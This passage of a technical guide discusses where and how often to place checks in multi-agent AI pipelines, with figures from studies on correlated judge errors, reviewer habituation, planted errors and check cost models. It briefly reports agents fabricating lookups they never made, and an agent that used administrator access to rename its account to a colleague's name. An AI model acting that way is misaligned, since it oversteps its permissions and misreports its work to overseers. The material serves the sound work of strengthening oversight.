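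| First checker accepts | Second checker accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents fewer shared errors than halving the second checker's error rate. Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively, using probes that read the models' internal activations. The benefit they measured was even smaller than in the table. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in different-family pairs. With another type, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

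Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so testing a pair on labelled claims is much more informative than knowing which companies made the models. The study used fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text written by another.

They also describe a test that needs no labels. The judges assess each claim and its opposite, such as "costs rose" and "costs fell" for two years with different costs. If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the collection and the models. It can't expose the rest, in which both judges consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

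### How human reviewers miss errors

People don't share a model's training, but they usually see its answer before they form their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures don't describe any real product, but they show that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong suggestion.

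Reviewers may also become less attentive with repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The reviewers may have read the agents' code less carefully, but the code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals and leave less to criticize. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

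Approval prompts for agents' actions come too often and contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

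The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The check should therefore be designed so that rejecting a claim takes no more work than approving it. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. For the Boeing figure, the reviewer could read the cost from the filing and type it in before seeing the researcher's figure, and the program could then compare the two.

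Human reviewers need a written condition as much as a model does. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

People can contribute to a check without reviewing every output. In Sung, Kim and Zhang's *VeriLA* (2025), people write the criteria for each agent and label a sample of its outputs. The system uses these labels to train a small classifier for each agent, and people then review mainly the outputs it flags. The case study covered only mathematics problems that break into simple steps, where it's much easier to agree on the right answer than for a business report.

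### Choosing a remedy for shared mistakes

The first step should usually be to give the checker the source. Kim and colleagues show that when judges relied on their own knowledge instead, each one overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A judge that has the filing can compare two numbers without already knowing either.

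A stronger judge is probably the next best improvement, because the checker's own error rate matters so much in Gorbett and colleagues' formula. Afoud and Wu propose using a stronger model only for judging, but they haven't tested this. In their pilot, a judge needed one or two calls per subtask and the agent needed seven to thirteen, so the extra cost would be modest. The benefit could be smaller than the formula suggests, since more accurate models tend to share more errors. At equal accuracy and price, a model from a different family is a sensible choice, but it shouldn't be the main protection.

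Another remedy is to check the work in a different form. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose agent writes the code for a web page, runs it, and examines a screenshot. If the agent only reread the code, it might repeat the reasoning that produced the mistake, but a missing button is obvious in a screenshot. The same mistake can still happen twice, contrary to what Meiklejohn suggests, because an agent that misunderstood the request will build the wrong page and then approve the screenshot.

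VERIMAP's results on programs support the idea, since planned tests that ran the code let through far fewer wrong programs than a generic judge that relied on the subtask's instruction. The comparison does not isolate the effect of running the code, because the planned tests also had more specific conditions and the judge could run code too.

For the Boeing report, recalculating the growth rate in code and reading the cost from the tagged accounts would both change the form of the evidence. Neither helps check the claim that supply chain disruptions raised costs, so a judge or a person has to read what the filing says about the cause.

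## Deciding where the checks should go

Every check takes time and can reject good work, so a team has to choose where checks will help most. Singh and Pawar conclude from the experiments behind the Boeing example that when a pipeline checks matters more than how it checks, and that the first handoff matters most. Their data support a narrower rule, that a pipeline should check a fact before a later step turns it into something harder to verify.

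### 346 false figures in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar took 140 questions about company filings from FinanceBench, a collection with expert answers. After the researcher step finished each question, a program altered two or three figures in its output, 346 in all. It changed amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The altered amounts were further off than the Boeing figure in the example, which is 12.8 percent too high. The analyst, writer and reviewer steps then worked from the altered text.

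In the first experiment, two checkers examined the output of every step. One was a model judge, GPT-4o, which couldn't see the filing and could only flag figures that looked suspicious. The other was a rule-based matcher that compared numbers with the expert answers, the evidence passages and the researcher step's original text. The table shows the share of planted errors each checker found.

| Output checked | Model judge | Matcher | At least one |
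|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers' performance dropped the most at the analyst step, which turns plain figures into ratios and growth rates. The reviewer step made little difference. In the final text, neither checker found 82 of the errors, or 23.7 percent.

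Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to errors becoming harder to see, but some errors had probably dropped out of the text, since a writer step doesn't use every number it receives. In their third experiment, more than a third of the planted figures disappeared from a pipeline that had no checks. A checker can't find a figure that has been dropped, and the first experiment doesn't separate dropped errors from hidden ones. The 23.7 percent may therefore overstate how many false figures reached the reader unnoticed.

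The second experiment compared five judges on the researcher step's output, where the errors were still plain numbers. Llama 3 70B found 51.4 percent of the errors, GPT-4o 72.0 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5 percent, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7 percent and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0 percent. For the four models with results by error type, altered percentages were easier to spot (71 to 98 percent found) than altered dollar amounts (49 to 86 percent), because a wrong amount is often plausible for a large company.

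Singh and Pawar describe this as a structural ceiling, and project that even the Qwen model would find only 60 to 65 percent of the errors in the final text. The ceiling applies to judges that don't have the filing. The matcher, which had the right values, found 91.9 percent at the same point. Singh and Pawar also give no false rejection rate for the five judges, so a model that flagged figures freely would have looked better than it was.

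### No checks, an end check and three gates

For the third experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. The first had no checks. The second ran a matcher once, after the reviewer step, and could only report what it found. The third ran the same matcher at all three handoffs, marked each refuted figure and added an instruction for the next step to use the corrected one.

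| Result | No checks | End check | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports with no planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Text quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates caught 266 errors. In 87 of them (32.7 percent), the false figure was removed but never replaced with the right one, which left a gap in the report. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error and correcting it as separate abilities, since an agent can reject a wrong input and still produce another wrong answer. When the program already has the right value, it can write that value directly into the text, so the correction doesn't depend on the next model following a note.

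The gated reports scored 0.51 points lower on quality than the reports with an end check, and Singh and Pawar attribute most of this difference to the gaps. Gating may reduce quality by less than that. The end check couldn't change the text, so its reports should have been about as good as the unchecked ones, but they scored 0.28 points higher. That difference presumably comes from chance variation in the runs or the scoring, and it is larger than the 0.23 points between the gated and unchecked reports. The evaluator also looked only at internal consistency, so a smooth report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

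Only one of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. This is encouraging, but calculating a false rejection rate would also require the number of correct values the gates examined.

### Timing and the power to correct

The gates ran earlier than the end check, and only the gates could get an error corrected. The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of correction. A fair test of timing would include an end check that could send the report back, and Singh and Pawar didn't run one. Their end check could not have lowered the survival rate however many errors it found, so the 2.3-point difference between it and no checks is noise.

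The gates were also given the true values, which is close to the best possible case. A gate in a working pipeline has to find those values in the filing first, and it will sometimes fail. Every error was also introduced at the researcher step, just before the first gate. This favours the first gate, which can't catch an explanation that the writer step makes up two steps later.

Singh and Pawar's case against late checks rests largely on the last gate, which caught 10.7 percent of the errors. They infer that the other 89.3 percent had become nearly impossible to recover. But the 10.7 percent is a share of all 346 errors, most of which were no longer in the text when it reached that gate. The gate caught a larger share of the errors still present.

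| Gate | Errors still present | Caught, share of all errors | Caught, share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| After researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

On this measure, the gate after the analyst step did almost as well as the one before it. The gate after the writer step did worse, but it was checking for errors that the two earlier gates had missed. In the first experiment, where no gate had removed the easy cases, a similar matcher found 67.1 percent of all planted errors in the final text. A checker that has the right numbers can evidently still find most false ones in finished prose.

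The middle column is also evidence against the claim that the first gate was responsible for most of the reduction in errors. That gate flagged 75.4 percent of the errors, but 70.2 percent were still in the analyst's text, so one warning was often not enough to get an error removed. The largest fall came after the next gate, from 70.2 to 24.6 percent, compared with a fall from 92.2 to 65.9 percent over the same step without checks.

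Singh and Pawar also give a formula in which the share of errors that survives a chain is the product of the shares that escape each gate. Here it gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6 percent. That implies the gates caught 89.4 percent of errors, but they actually caught 76.9 percent.

Multiplying works only if each rate describes the errors that got past the earlier gates, and these rates don't. The later gates mostly flagged the same errors again. Of the 85 errors that escaped the gate after the researcher step, the other two gates caught five. All three ran the same matcher, so a number in a format it couldn't read would pass every time. (The measured survival rate of 16.2 percent is lower than the 23.1 percent that no gate caught, probably because some uncaught figures dropped out of the text by themselves.)

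A check that leads to a correction still does far more good than one that only reports. Both checkers' losses at the analyst step also suggest that conversion makes errors harder to find, although missing figures may explain part of those losses. Singh and Pawar recommend something close to this rule for other kinds of pipeline, advising a check just before a step that destroys the means of verification.

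### Where research agents' errors begin

Research agents, which search the web in several rounds and then write a report, provide some evidence of how often errors begin early when nobody has planted them. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) divided the work of six such agents into single claims and planned actions, and compared the claims with the documents each agent had retrieved.

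The 100 questions in DeepHalluBench include 75 chosen because two other agents had made many errors on them and 25 altered so that no correct answer exists. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

Three of the agents show enough of their intermediate work that an error can be followed through a run. Zhan and colleagues divided each of these agents' runs into thirds and linked each false claim to later false claims and actions that seemed to follow from it. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that started a chain came in the first third. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer of these early errors, and more than 40 percent of its errors came in the last third.

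Changing Salesforce's model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on 20 questions barely changed its share of late propagation, which went from 43.4 to 42.7 percent. The pattern may therefore depend more on the workflow than on the model. If so, a team wouldn't have to move its checks after every model upgrade.

Errors that affect later steps tend to start early partly because an early error has more later steps to affect. The researchers inferred the links between steps from wording, without re-running anything. False claims seldom redirected the research. In the five agents with visible plans, only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of planned actions built on an earlier false claim, but false claims could still reach the report.

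The agents used much more of what they found early than what they found later, even when their searches improved. A check after the first round of searching therefore covers the material that shapes the report most. The agents also left between 4 and 28 percent of the user's conditions unaddressed. Checking individual claims can't reveal these omissions, so the plan needs its own check against the request.

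The instructions that start a run should also be checked. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. Every later check would then have compared the work with the wrong task. Checking the instructions against the user's own words takes little effort and is needed only once per run.

### What a coordinator adds

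Some systems leave the checking to a coordinator, an agent that assigns work to others and examines the results before combining them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs in 260 combinations of design, model and task collection. In the "independent" design, several agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The paper reports an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent.

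The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the run logs, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. The single agent failed on 53 percent of the tasks, so independent agents could not have failed even twice as often, let alone 17 times. The study's ratio for failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

A theoretical limit supports the same conclusion. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that work on separate parts of a task. They have the same error rate, their errors are independent, and any one error ruins the result. The task then fails at most n times as often as a single agent errs. If four agents each err 5 percent of the time, the task fails 18.5 percent of the time, which is 3.7 times as often.

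Amplification also didn't predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for each system's other features. Their counts of factual errors are more informative. Designs in which agents checked each other's work made on average 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6 percent more. A coordinator helped most with forgotten context, where the error rate was 8.3 percent with a coordinator and 24.1 percent for independent agents. The rates were closer for numerical errors, the kind in the Boeing report, at 18.3 percent with a coordinator and 23.2 percent for independent agents.

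Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks overall. Systems with a coordinator succeeded on 46.3 percent of tasks and single agents on 46.6 percent. The coordinator systems did better on financial analysis (63 percent compared with 35) but worse on a planning game whose steps depend on each other (28 percent compared with 57). Independent agents reached about 55 percent on the financial tasks with no checking, so most of the gain seems to come from dividing the work. Since a coordinator also plans, divides and combines the work, we can't tell from the study what its checks contribute.

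### Placing checks in a chain

For a chain like the Boeing pipeline, a team can write down the form each claim takes at each handoff and what a checker could compare it with. The check belongs at the last handoff where the checker can still compare the two directly.

The pipeline should check the cost of goods sold before the analyst step calculates with it, and the growth rate before the writer step uses it to describe a trend. The supply chain explanation first appears in the writer's text, so it can be checked only after the writer step. The reviewer step barely changes the text, so a resource-intensive check needs to run either before or after that step, not both.

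If a team can run only one check, the best place for it depends on where errors begin. Suppose the check can send work back and detects errors at the same rates as the matcher in Singh and Pawar's first experiment. Placed after the researcher step, it catches 91.9 percent of the errors that begin there and none that begin later. Placed at the end, it catches 67.1 percent of all errors, if later errors are about as easy to find as the planted ones. The early check therefore catches more errors only if more than about 73 percent of them begin at the researcher step (0.671 / 0.919 ≈ 0.73).

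In Singh and Pawar's experiment, that share was 100 percent by design. It can be much lower, since VeriTrail attributed only 20 percent of the errors it caught in book summaries to the first stage. A team can estimate its own share by tracing a few dozen past errors. Each repair is also smaller when the check comes early, so the early position may be the better choice even if the share is somewhat below 73 percent.

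Checking every step can also interfere with the work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent that knew a verifier would choose among its proposals, and was told to vary them, solved fewer tasks than it did with no verifier. Ordinary checks on each step barely changed how the agent worked.

Checks may also take resources from the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a handoff with a fixed token budget that must cover the summary, the next agent's work, the check and one retry. The check is worthwhile if the agent fails no more often with a check, a possible retry and fewer tokens for its work than it would with no check and the extra tokens. A high detection rate alone doesn't guarantee this.

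### Before branches merge

A merge point is a step that combines the outputs of several branches, such as one branch that collects Boeing's costs and another that collects its revenue. Each branch needs a check before the merge, because a rejection at that point still shows which branch to repair. In the example of four agents that each err 5 percent of the time, correcting 80 percent of each agent's errors after these checks would lower the chance of an error in the combined result from 18.5 to 3.9 percent.

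The combined text needs a second check to confirm that the branches' figures cover the same year and the same part of the company. If the branches answered the same question, the check should also determine whether they read the source separately, because if they didn't, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Singh and Pawar recommend gates at merge points too, although they tested only a straight chain. The independent design in the scaling study merges outputs without checking them, and its 4.6 percent increase in factual errors suggests that doing so does modest harm on average.

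### Before anything enters memory

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured the damage a false memory entry can do by planting wrong values in an agent's memory and following them through a conversation. The agent's failure rate rose by 43 percentage points, and 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the false record. At the end of the conversation, 80 percent of the wrong values were still in memory.

The errors were also hard to diagnose afterwards. When a model looked for the cause without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the errors to the answering step, because the record appeared to support the answer. These results come from only 20 scenes and one mid-sized model, but they are a good reason to check a claim before saving it, even when a similar check will run at the end.

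The simplest such check is to refuse any claim without a source. Wang and colleagues judged which type of control would have dealt most directly with each of their 95 failures. They most often chose records of where stored facts came from, which they picked for 20 runs. Most of these were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a lookup it never made. However, nobody re-ran the agents with that control in place.

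A source may not support the claim attached to it, so important entries also need a check that compares the two. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) asks a model several times whether the original context supports a proposed entry, and saves the entry only if the average score is high enough. Repetition reduces random mistakes but not ones the model makes every time.

### Before an action that can't be undone

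Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's name.

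A check for such actions belongs immediately before they take effect, and it has to examine the exact command or message, because the details may have changed since the plan was approved. In this case, it would have been enough to ask whether the task called for any change to user accounts.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) applies this rule to customer service. Its agent can look up records and write to customers freely, but the program pauses to check any change to the company's records before the agent makes it. This keeps the number of checks low.

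The boundary lets through some messages that should be checked, though. An email that promises a refund changes no record, but the company can't unsend it and may have to honour the promise. It makes more sense to sort actions by whether they can be reversed than by whether they alter a database. The check should also run after a retry, since a model may word a repeated request differently and the receiving system may then carry out both.

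### When an end check is enough

The best evidence for checking late comes from software development. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven models and two collections of tasks. In four of the designs, a separate model examined the finished work in a fresh session, ran its own tests, and reported any problems for the agent to fix. Singh and Pawar's experiment had no end check of this kind.

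| Type of check | Gain, command-line tasks | Gain, software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 points | −0.3 to 3.6 points |
| Same agent rechecks at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points |
| Separate model reviews at the end | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points |

The ranges show each design's average over the seven models, but individual models varied widely. On software repairs, one model gained up to 20.7 points from a separate reviewer, while another lost 3.4 points with one of the designs.

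In one task, an agent had translated an old COBOL program into Python and tested it successfully. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version printed a minus sign where the original did not. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it.

This shows that a check at the end can work well when it can send work back, but not that late checks are better than early ones. The reminders prompted the agent to check its own work, whereas the most successful reviews came from another model, so the comparison mixes timing with the choice of checker. The finished program was also still easy to test, because its output is either right or wrong however many steps went into writing it, whereas a phrase like "significant cost headwinds" can't be tested that way.

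An end check therefore suits work whose final output can still be compared directly with independent evidence. Re-running the steps must also not use too many resources or have side effects, which rules out a pipeline that has already sent emails or saved false entries to memory. There must also be time to fix the errors the check finds. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the reviewer correctly found that a program didn't clean up after a cancelled job, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had fixed the problem.

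The team also needs to know where to restart. Afoud and Wu point out that unless the checks match the stages, a rejection doesn't show which stage was faulty, and the team has to start over. A run record helps, because someone can trace the rejected claim to its origin and restart there. But restarting with nothing changed often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

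A pipeline with good checks at every handoff should still briefly check its final output. In 25 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written, which no check between agents could have caught. The final check should also treat a test that crashed or never finished as no result, as *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) does in its scoring, because a pipeline that checks only for reported errors would let the work through.

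## Working out what checks cost and how many to run

Whether to run no check, one, or two depends on how often the step produces a wrong result, how often the check passes wrong results or rejects correct ones, what the check costs, and how much damage a wrong result does.

### One, two or three checks per step

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives exact formulas for a chain that checks every step and tries again after a rejection. Let e be the chance that a step's output is wrong, m the check's miss rate, r its false rejection rate, and t the number of checks, all of which must accept. An attempt passes in one of two ways:

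- The output is correct and every check accepts it, with probability a = (1 − e)(1 − r)^t.
- The output is wrong and every check accepts it, with probability b = e·m^t.

A step therefore needs 1/(a + b) attempts on average, and a fraction q = b/(a + b) of accepted outputs are wrong. If a check takes c model calls, a chain of n steps takes an average of n(1 + tc)/(a + b) calls and fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. This assumes that attempts and checks are independent and that any wrong output ruins the result.

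This example uses the earlier chain of 20 steps, with e = 5 percent and m = 20 percent, and adds r = 5 percent and a check that costs half as much as a model call. With one check per step, a is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and b is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so about 1.1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong.

| Checks per step | Chain fails | Cost in calls | Last check pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
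| 0 | 64% | 20 | – |
| 1 | 20% | 33 | 29 calls |
| 2 | 5% | 47 | 90 calls |
| 3 | 1% | 61 | 410 calls |

The last column divides the extra calls by the reduction in failures. Each check adds 13 to 15 calls, but later checks have fewer failures left to prevent. If someone would notice a failed chain and rerun it for 20 calls, even one check isn't worth running. If a failure would send a wrong figure to a client, three checks may be worthwhile.

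Each independent check multiplies the odds of error in an accepted output by m/(1 − r), which is 0.21 here. A check that accepts wrong and correct outputs at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, however many times it runs.

Suppose the second check always repeats the first one's result, as two rules might if they use the same faulty parser to read the filing. Then a and b keep their one-check values, and the chain still fails 20 percent of the time but uses 44 calls instead of 33.

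Most pairs of checks fall between these cases, since checkers tend to share errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families. At that correlation, with false rejections still independent, two checks would lower the failure rate to 11 percent instead of 5. The second check would then be worth running only if a failure cost more than about 150 calls. The nine judges that Kohli tested were worth about 2.2 independent votes but would still require nine calls.

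*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that even if an extra check adds little on average, it can be valuable in a small, identifiable group of cases where a single vote would change the panel's decision. A panel could therefore save money by calling its most expensive checker only when the other votes are nearly tied.

### What false rejections cost

Of 1,000 outputs in the example, 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. A single check rejects about 48 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. These mistakes hardly matter when a rejection only triggers another attempt. But if a person spends ten minutes on each rejected output, reviewing all 88 takes nearly 15 hours, including about eight hours on correct outputs.

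The number of calls also rises quickly when a pipeline stacks stricter checks. If the false rejection rate were 30 percent instead of 5, the chain would need 44 calls with one check and 86 with two.

False alarm rates far above 30 percent occur in practice. *FinVerBench* (2026) gave models financial statements, some with planted errors. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 detectable errors without rejecting any of the 43 clean statements, while four other models rejected between 21 and 84 percent of the clean ones. Their arithmetic was usually right, but they mistook real gaps between the line items of a simplified statement for accounting errors. A rule-based check raised no false alarms but missed errors that its rules didn't cover. These models date from 2025, but a newer judge can still fail this way if its instructions don't explain what a simplified statement leaves out.

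Retrying doesn't help with a misunderstanding like that, because the judge will reject every correct attempt for the same reason. The formulas also assume unlimited fresh attempts, so they leave out the effects of a retry limit. In the example with one check, suppose the pipeline allows two attempts and keeps the last output even if the check rejects it. The chain fails 25 percent of the time instead of 20. If the pipeline instead stops and calls a person when the last attempt is rejected, it does so in about 14 percent of runs with two attempts and about 1 percent with three.

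### Checking after several steps

A pipeline can also run k steps before it checks, then go back to the last accepted point if the check finds an error. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives the expected cost as

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k).

There are n/k segments, each attempt at a segment costs k + c calls, and all k steps are right with probability (1 − e)^k. For 16 steps with e = 4.9 percent and a check that costs one call, the totals are:

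| Steps between checks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in calls | 34 | 27 | 24 | 27 | 38 |

Frequent checks waste money on correct work, and rare ones throw away many good steps along with a bad one. The cheapest interval is

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − e).

Here that gives 3.99, which rounds to four steps. When errors are rare and checks cost little, k* is close to √(c/e), so a check that costs four times as much should run about half as often.

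The formula assumes a perfect check, which accepts a segment exactly when every step in it is right. It also assumes that checking sixteen steps takes no more work than checking one. If the work grows in proportion to the length, as it roughly does when a judge has to read everything, the best interval is one step, because waiting saves nothing and risks wasting more steps. Long intervals suit checks with a large fixed overhead, such as a test suite that takes ten minutes to start.

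The two methods can also be combined. In one calculation, a chain of 1,020 steps has e = 5 percent, a good step check (m = 1 percent, r = 5 percent) uses a fifth of a call, and a perfect segment check uses two calls. Segment checks alone bring the total to about 1.81 calls per step. Step checks alone bring it to 1.63, because each step needs two checks to keep chain failures below 5 percent. Combining one step check per step with a segment check every 51 steps requires 1.41 calls per step and lets no errors through. The step checks remove most of the errors, so the chain rarely has to redo a segment.

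### The tests on GPT-6 Astra

The same researchers tested their formulas on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. Each calculation multiplied the previous result by one number, added another, and kept the last 16 digits. In a separate calibration set, the model got 4.9 percent of steps wrong. The formula predicted that 45 percent of unchecked chains would end correctly, and 51 of 100 did.

The researchers then used a program as a perfect segment check and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. Of the intervals tested, those that used the fewest calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. When each check counted as one call and ran every four steps, the predicted number of calls was 24.4 and the measured number was 24.2.

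In a harder test, the researchers had to choose a policy in advance. Using only the calibration data, they fixed a rule for selecting among no checks, voting among repeated answers, step checks, going back after a failed segment check, and a combination of the last two. The policy had to keep failures below 10 percent, counting each check as 0.874 of a model call. The rule selected a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy also used the least compute of those that met the target. It had one failure and averaged the equivalent of 25.2 model calls, exactly as predicted.

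The segment check in this test was unusually easy because ordinary code combined the four formulas in each segment into one, so a single comparison covered all four steps. The researchers didn't count this work in the cost. Four paragraphs about Boeing's costs can't be combined this way, so the result is good evidence for the arithmetic but little evidence of how cheaply a pipeline that writes text could check several steps at once.

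A single error rate also described the model poorly. Some steps in a chain produced wrong answers much more often than others, so retrying a difficult step helps less than the formula implies. The researchers tried taking the most common of 15 answers at every step on six chains and got all six right, but this takes 240 calls per chain.

### Choosing which steps to check

If some steps are much riskier than others, checking them all equally wastes money. *SWE-VERIFIER* measured this waste on 500 software repair tasks with two coding agents. Each check compares several proposed actions and picks one, so its cost includes generating the alternatives. In the selective version, a small trained model scores each proposed action, and the check runs only if the score is low.

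| Steps checked | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Relative cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| All, by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| All, by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Under 4%, by the trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Selective checking gained each agent a modest 1.7 points, and success rates varied by 0.5 to 1.4 points between repeated runs. The cost figures also exclude the small model. The difference in cost is much clearer than the gains, since checking every step at least doubled the cost and added at most one point.

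Checking on a fixed schedule didn't work either. In single runs with MiniMax, checking every fifth step solved 75.0 percent of tasks at 1.39 times the cost. Checking only the closing steps, about 4 percent of the total, solved 76.6 percent at 1.29 times the cost.

More checking can lower an agent's success rate. On 202 tasks with less predictable outcomes, the agent solved 68.5 percent alone, 72.3 percent when one version of the trained checker intervened on 0.5 percent of steps, and 67.2 percent when the checker chose every action. The researchers suggest that this drop occurred because the checker had learned from clearly different actions, whereas one agent's alternatives often differ only slightly.

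Checks can save more work than they add. The same researchers calculate that an agent that uses its own model to check 15 percent of its steps would have to finish in 22 percent fewer steps to break even. The largest reduction they saw was 19 percent, with checks on every step. A net saving is more likely when a short check comes just before work that takes much more computation. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that turns written problems into optimization models, and reports that running short checks before the system writes and debugs code lowers the total computation.

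### When a tool silently gets worse

These calculations treat m and r as fixed, but a check can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Suppose a rule in the Boeing pipeline reads filings through an extraction tool, and the layout of the filings changes. The rule still runs and costs the same, but it catches fewer errors.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyze how to divide a budget for checks when a pipeline can't observe whether its tool is working. The pipeline can use no check, a cheap test that depends on the tool, an independent reviewer, or an expensive robust check. It receives a noisy signal of the tool's condition, such as two tools disagreeing more often than usual. After each signal, it updates the probability that the tool has degraded and picks the option with the lowest expected cost, which includes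 the check itself and a penalty for wrong outputs.

When only the cheap test can degrade, the best policy has a single threshold. The pipeline uses the cheap test while the probability of degradation is below that threshold, then switches to the best of the other three options. In one example, an error carries a penalty of 10, the cheap test costs 0.35, the robust check costs 1.5, and a degraded test catches a fifth of the errors it normally would. The pipeline should then switch to the robust check once the probability of degradation reaches about 35 percent.

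Sometimes the best option after the switch is to run no check. A robust check is worth running only if it costs at most λμ(1 − g)ρ, where λ is the penalty, μ the chance that the incoming work is wrong, g the chance that the step itself fails, and ρ the share of incoming errors that the check catches. If the penalty is 10, only 10 percent of incoming work is wrong, and g is 8 percent, even a perfect check saves at most 10 × 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.92, so a check that costs 1.5 is not worth running.

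In a simulation of the first example, the adaptive policy left 13.7 percent of outputs wrong, compared with 18.3 percent for the best fixed mixture of checks at the same average spending. The advantage disappeared when the signal carried no information or when the cheap test remained the best choice even after it had degraded.

Anand and Singh invented all of these rates and gave them to their simulated pipeline in advance, so the analysis shows when adapting can help, but not how much a real pipeline would gain. The most practical lesson is that adapting requires an informative signal. A team can create one by regularly sending a few outputs with known errors through the check. A rise in the share that pass would show that the check is missing more errors.

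### Waiting time and human time

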